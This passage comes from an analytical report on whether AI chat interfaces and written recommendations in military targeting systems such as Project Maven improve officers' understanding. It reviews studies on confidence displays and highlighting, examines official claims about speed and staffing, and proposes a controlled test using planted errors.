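A percentage can mislead even when it is accurate, because readers disagree about what it measures. In a separate project, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight regular AI users. When shown a chatbot's answer with a confidence figure such as 85%, some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check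 it again. The hybrid's likelihood field therefore explains what the 71% counts.

The same researchers then showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw a confidence label or percentage, some saw source labels, and some saw neither. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The difference was only 0.15 points, even though one of the wrong answers gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times too high. The differences between types of indicator disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, but an officer has to decide before learning that.

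The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. The experiment therefore shows that people react weakly to such indicators, but it does not show whether a well-calibrated one would help them find errors.

Another approach is to mark the doubtful parts of a text. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers correct AI-written code. Each programmer did one task with no highlighting, one with highlights on tokens the AI had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens most earlier programmers had changed.

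| Highlighting | Average time | Highlighted tokens changed | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | Not applicable | 38% |
| Low probability | 9.6 minutes | 26% | 30% |
| Changed by earlier programmers | 8.6 minutes | 65% | 50% |

Highlighting based on earlier changes made people significantly faster than highlighting based on the AI's own probabilities. The differences in tests passed could have been due to chance. The AI often gave low probabilities to correct code, such as a new variable's name, where many choices would have worked. A language model writing about 7031 might similarly split its probability between "aircraft" and "contact" when only the wording, and not the facts, is uncertain.

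The result supports taking scores from known outcomes rather than the model's own probabilities. But the earlier programmers had corrected the same three pieces of code, so their changes were close to an answer key. A targeting system would have to predict errors in cases that nobody has corrected yet, which is much harder.

Highlighting can also make the rest of a text look safer than it is. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. Highlighting based on comparing several answers would miss an error that the model makes every time, as would the repeated questions in section 8.

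### Testing the parts together

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested a display that had most of the parts of a hybrid. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw each answer as a diagram that linked the main claim to points for or against it and showed a percentage on every part. Other groups saw the answer with a single percentage, with uncertain words shaded, or on its own.

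The diagram did not make people more accurate: they were right 65% of the time with it and 66% with the plain answer. It also made them less likely to check. They ran a web search for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% with the plain answer, and opened fewer of the links provided. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw the plain answer (73% against 67%), even though the shading was meant to warn them about uncertainty.

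Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, they judged it no better than people who had only the answer. The percentages may be part of the reason, because they were based on the confidence stated by GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. The researchers adjusted these figures for the diagram but did not choose answers for the quality of their scores, so the experiment does not show how people would use the same layout with well-calibrated scores.

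The drop in checking is a more serious problem for a targeting display. The most useful advice in the hybrid for 7031 is to compare the aircraft with the flight plans, but a neat table could make an officer feel that the work is already done.

None of these experiments tested a complete hybrid in a targeting task. The Navy's prototype after the *Vincennes* showed officers an evidence list in simulated air defence, but without a calibrated probability or a language model's prose. In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, people handled wrong suggestions better with text and a heat map than with text alone. That is encouraging for combined displays, though neither part was a score. A proper test of the hybrid for 7031 would compare it with the paragraph and with the map, using the same facts and both sound and unsound recommendations. It would also have to record whether officers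 looked up the flight plans.

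## The evidence that chat interfaces improve commanders' understanding

Armed forces gave Maven to their staffs without waiting for such a test. Officers and officials have mostly defended the system with figures about speed, targets, staff and users. Some writers also make claims about understanding. Delaporte (2026) argues in *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator* that officers who can question a database in ordinary language need less time to understand a situation.

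These are the main claims, with what each one measures:

| Claim | Who made it, and when | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a staff of more than 2,000 | Emelia Probasco, August 2024 | Staff | Probasco |
| Language models make targeting five times faster | Unnamed intelligence official, in a 2026 book | Speed | CSIS |
| Language models raised capacity from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day | Katrina Manson, May 2026 | Number of targets | GZERO Media |
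| AI turns hours or days of work into seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, March 2026 | Speed | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
| Maven helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days | Cameron Stanley, September 2026 | Number of targets | Harper |
| Maven's users have doubled since January, and "everybody wants this" | James Mazol, a Pentagon research official, September 2026 | Users and satisfaction | Harper |
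| Analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data | Drew Cukor, March 2026 | Time, from memory | CSIS |
| Conversational AI shortens the time needed to understand a situation | Murielle Delaporte, April 2026 | Nothing measured; inferred from demonstrations | Delaporte |

Only the last claim is about understanding, and none of the figures comes from a test of what officers knew.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

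The staffing figure comes from Probasco's study of the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. Probasco concluded that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven had matched an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000 people that many consider the most efficient in American military history.

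Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later dated the result to 2022, while CSIS, which quotes Probasco's original passage, attributes it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. If 2022 is right, the soldiers achieved it before Palantir had shown its chatbot to the public. If the later date is right, they could have used an early language model, but Probasco describes computer vision, satellite data, a map and a workflow for sending requests up the chain of command. The comparison is therefore not evidence for written recommendations.

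Probasco doesn't define the two cells' performance, so it is also hard to tell exactly what the 20 people matched. Soldiers in an exercise fire at practice targets, whereas the cell in Iraq faced a real enemy.

Army leaders hoped to eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people worked on separate targets, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Delaporte's article quotes the writer Alex Hollings, who says Maven can already propose up to 1,000 targets an hour. Proposing a target is much easier than judging one well, so Hollings's figure doesn't mean that the Army has reached its goal.

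### The fivefold gain

Both figures for language models come from reporting by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven. According to CSIS, an unnamed official in the book credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. The other figure, a rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day, is also a fivefold increase, so the two may be the same estimate. Neither CSIS nor GZERO Media explains how the increase was measured.

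*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses where the gain might come from. Manson says the language models are speeding up the processes that lead to a quick decision, not finding targets through computer vision. This could mean that staff find documents faster, fill in forms faster or read fewer reports before deciding. Each would raise the number of targets, but they would affect understanding quite differently.

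Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day. American forces have struck about 7% as many, based on Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or 342 a day. Staff may process many targets and rightly reject them, so the difference isn't a sign of failure. But a processing rate doesn't show how many targets they rejected, or whether they rejected the right ones.

The number of strikes may not be due to AI either. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson points out that hitting 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war "doesn't have to be because of AI". However, Central Command credits AI with speeding up its work.

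Newer products are meant to be even faster. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on one built from software agents. The "within seconds" in the headline is a goal for how soon the options reach the commander, and it doesn't include the time the commander needs to read them.

Manson, the source of the most-quoted speed figures, also warns, according to GZERO Media, that decisions now move so fast that people are losing the ability to verify them. Manson told Hendrix that, to show it vets targets adequately, the military would have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target.

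### A hundred thousand users

According to Harper, Mazol attributed the growth in Maven's users, from about 50,000 in January 2026, to the Iran war and to people seeing what the system could do. But a count of users also includes people who were required to use it. Terrill (2026) reports in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* that every Marine unit had to start using a tool inside Maven on 7 July. Commanders had to activate their licences and make sure key staff did the same. The Army has told its staff college to put Maven in the core curriculum.

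The Marine tool, a recent addition to Maven, is a poor example for supporters of prose. Marines used to write situation reports as narrative documents, but they now enter separate data points, which AI tools gather into a dashboard for commanders. Officials say the change will save time and paperwork, although Terrill gives no measurements.

Terrill also repeats CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". In the original explainer, this claim follows a description of the screen and of how people check the AI's labels. CSIS cites no test of rigour or judgement; it infers the claim from the software's features, though someone reading it in a news report could easily take it for a finding.

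### The best case for language models

The strongest argument for Maven starts with the work it replaces, which left people little time to understand the facts they collected. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that before such technologies people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS describes analysts who consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another.

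Cukor's percentages are a recollection, but they show how large the benefit could be. Suppose an analyst used to spend 100 minutes on each target, 97 of them gathering data, and software cuts the gathering by 90%. What happens to the analysis depends on how many targets the analyst now has to handle:

| Targets per analyst | Total time per target | Gathering data | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 100 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 90.3 minutes |
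| 5 times as many | 20 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| 10 times as many | 10 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 18 seconds |

An analyst with five times as many targets still has more than three times as long to think about each one as before, but an analyst with ten times as many has only a tenth as long. Thinking time per target is unchanged when the number of targets rises a little under eightfold. The same software could therefore improve or damage an analyst's understanding, depending on whether commanders use the time saved to examine targets or to add more.

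Joining databases can produce much of this saving on its own. As early as 2011, Palantir's data platform showed that American forces in Afghanistan had raided one location at least 20 times, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

The case for language models is stronger where the facts are in text. A model can summarise 300 intelligence reports, which a map can't, and an officer who doesn't know how to write a database query can still type a question. NATO forces practise "mission command", in which a commander sets the aim and lets units decide how to achieve it. Delaporte argues that a unit that can ask questions of its own data and generate options quickly may depend less on headquarters. This could be valuable when an enemy is jamming communications, if the unit can run the model on its own computers.

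Delaporte then divides Palantir's chatbot demonstration into the steps of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the orienting step, the chatbot suggests what kind of enemy unit the analyst has found, and Delaporte treats this as turning raw data into situational awareness. But the analyst has only received a conclusion. To understand it, the analyst would need to know what evidence supports it and what else the unit might be, and the demonstration doesn't test whether the analyst knows either.

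Supporters also argue that better information saves lives. Kraus recounts an American raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom human screeners had missed. One member of the Maven team claimed that ten civilians killed by an American drone in Kabul would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Both examples concern computer vision rather than chat interfaces. At the time of the raid, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Nobody can check the claim about Kabul, because it depends on what an algorithm would have detected and whether the operators would have believed it.

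Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's targeting has reduced harm or become more accurate. The rise in deaths doesn't prove that AI caused them, since commanders may have ordered more strikes or chosen targets closer to civilians. But it makes the claim about saving lives harder to accept without figures. Like the arguments in favour, it concerns the whole system, so it can't show the separate effect of a written recommendation.

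### Trials of software that proposes plans

The US Air Force came closer to a controlled comparison in 2025 with a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces, worked on simulated problems with and without AI tools. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all of the software's options were workable.

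The Air Force later reported better results. With the best tool, 97% of the options were viable, compared with 48% of those that people produced unaided in about 19 minutes. Picking the best of several tools exaggerates the software's advantage, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

These results measure quality as well as speed, and they show that software can propose good plans. However, the published results do not separate language models from other kinds of AI or compare prose with a map. If 97 of 100 options are sound, the officer's understanding matters most for the other three, but the results do not include how often officers accepted an unworkable option.

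In 2024, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory described COA-GPT, which used the language model GPT-4 to plan battles in a modified version of the computer game *StarCraft II*. They gave the model a written mission and information about the terrain and forces, and it proposed a plan. A person could ask for changes in ordinary language. The researchers ran the plans in the game and compared the results with those of programs that had learned by trial and error.

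The model in COA-GPT quickly wrote usable plans and could revise them to suit a commander. But the game scored the plans. The researchers did not ask officers to decide which plans to trust, or plant bad ones to see whether anyone would notice. The study is good evidence that a language model can help write a plan, but it provides little evidence of what a commander learns from reading one.

NATO has begun its own experiments. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (30 November 2026) reports that Colonel Arnel David, who leads the alliance's adoption of Maven, was running its first AI wargaming experiment of this kind at Oxford Brookes University. The article gives no results. David says the main obstacle is a "frozen middle" of officers who would rather keep using PowerPoint. Some of them may simply dislike change, but others may understand a situation better from slides they made themselves.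 Only a comparison could show whether they do.

The closest evidence about understanding therefore comes from older or civilian experiments. The convoy experiments in section 9 tested wrong suggestions, and short reasons helped in one of them, but no language model wrote those reasons. The chest X-ray experiment used generated text and planted errors, but its participants were doctors and medical students.

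### The school in Minab

A strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab shows that a commander may need information that no fluent summary would supply. A Tomahawk missile killed 175 people there early in the 2026 war. In March, Defense One summarised the Pentagon's preliminary findings, citing *The New York Times*. The building had once belonged to an adjacent Iranian military base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target.

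These findings point to an outdated record, but they do not establish that a language model chose the school, ranked it or described it to an officer. Defense One reports that a Pentagon programmer said the department had built a "Claude-based system" into many important decisions, but the remark was about the department in general. The article also says that Claude does not directly recommend targets, which is still disputed.

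Defense One infers that Maven let the military select targets faster than people could validate them. That is possible. A slower process might have included a fresh look at satellite images, so speed may have removed the last chance to catch the mistake. But speed may not have caused it, since the record had been wrong for about ten years or more and nobody had corrected it.

No display format alone would have solved the problem. A map drawn from the old record would have placed the school inside a base, and a language model faithfully summarizing the same record could have written that the building was part of a military compound. An evidence table would have helped only if it showed when someone last confirmed the building's use and an officer treated an old date as a reason to check again.

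### A test that would measure understanding

Comparisons of staff work before and after Maven can't isolate the chatbot's effect because too many other things differ. The older staffs had scattered data and no chatbot, while the newer ones work with combined data, a map, ranking algorithms and a chatbot. A fair test of written recommendations would give every officer the same combined data and vary only how the screen presents it.

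Suppose 96 officers who approve or advise on strikes each judge 80 simulated cases. They see 20 as a map with scores, 20 as a checklist, 20 as a written recommendation and 20 as a hybrid. The researchers rotate the formats so that a quarter of the officers see each case in each format. A current language model writes the recommendations from the case files, because prose polished by the researchers might be better than what officers would get in practice.

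In each set of 20, eight recommendations are unsound. The planted errors should be of several kinds, since a format that exposes one may hide another:

| Planted error | Example | How an officer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Old record | A file lists a school as a barracks | Check the date of the record and ask for a new image |
| Wrong location | A device reports its own position as the enemy's | Compare the target with the positions of friendly forces |
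| Sensor fault | A misaligned radar puts an airliner outside its corridor | Compare the track with a second radar |
| Missing check | Nobody has looked at the civilian flight plans | Notice the gap and ask for the plans |
| Faulty reasoning | An aircraft's descent becomes a sign of attack, although it is near an airport | Look at the map and consider a landing |

Targeting equipment has given the wrong location before. Manson told Hendrix that in an early strike in Afghanistan in 2001, a targeting device lost power and reset to its own coordinates when it restarted, so the missile hit the Americans who had called for it.

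Officers can approve each recommendation, reject it or open further records before deciding, and the software logs which records they open. They have 45 seconds for half of the cases and five minutes for the other half. In the shorter cases, an average reader would have about 15 seconds left after reading a 120-word recommendation. Comparing the two sets of cases would show whether written recommendations help when there is time to check them and do harm when there isn't. An average over all cases could hide this difference.

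After some of the cases, the screen goes blank and the officer answers questions. A few concern facts and their meaning, as in the tests of situation awareness in section 5. The others ask about what is unknown:

- Which of the required checks has nobody done?
- When did anyone last confirm what this building is used for?
- Which of these reports come from the same original source?
- What single piece of information would change your decision?

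Researchers should offer "I don't know" as an answer and score it separately from a false belief. An officer who doesn't know whether anyone has confirmed the building's use may ask, but one who wrongly believes that an analyst confirmed it last week has no reason to. If written recommendations produced more correct answers about the enemy's actions but also more false beliefs of this kind, a single score for understanding could hide the increase in false beliefs.

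With 96 officers, the test would yield 768 judgements of unsound recommendations in each format. If the judgements were independent, the difference in acceptance rates between two formats would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 20 officers, the margin would be about 11 points, wider than the gaps of 6 or 7 points in the X-ray experiment. A trial with one headquarters staff could easily miss an important difference.

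Unsound recommendations would also be far more common in this test than officers would hope to see in service, and people who find an error every few minutes stay suspicious. A second session should therefore include only one unsound recommendation in 20, to test whether officers still catch it after many sound ones.

Chat should be tested separately from written recommendations because it lets officers ask questions. One group of officers could question a language model about each case while another searched the same files with an ordinary search box. Some of the model's answers should contain errors. The officers' questions would be as useful to study as their decisions, because an officer who never asks about flight plans may never learn that nobody compared them.

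The Army already has exercises suited to such a test. Probasco describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in 90-day cycles, each tied to a military exercise that quickly showed what worked. General Michael Kurilla, an early champion of the project at the corps, judged its progress by how efficient targeting became. The Army could also use these exercises to count how many planted errors officers catch.
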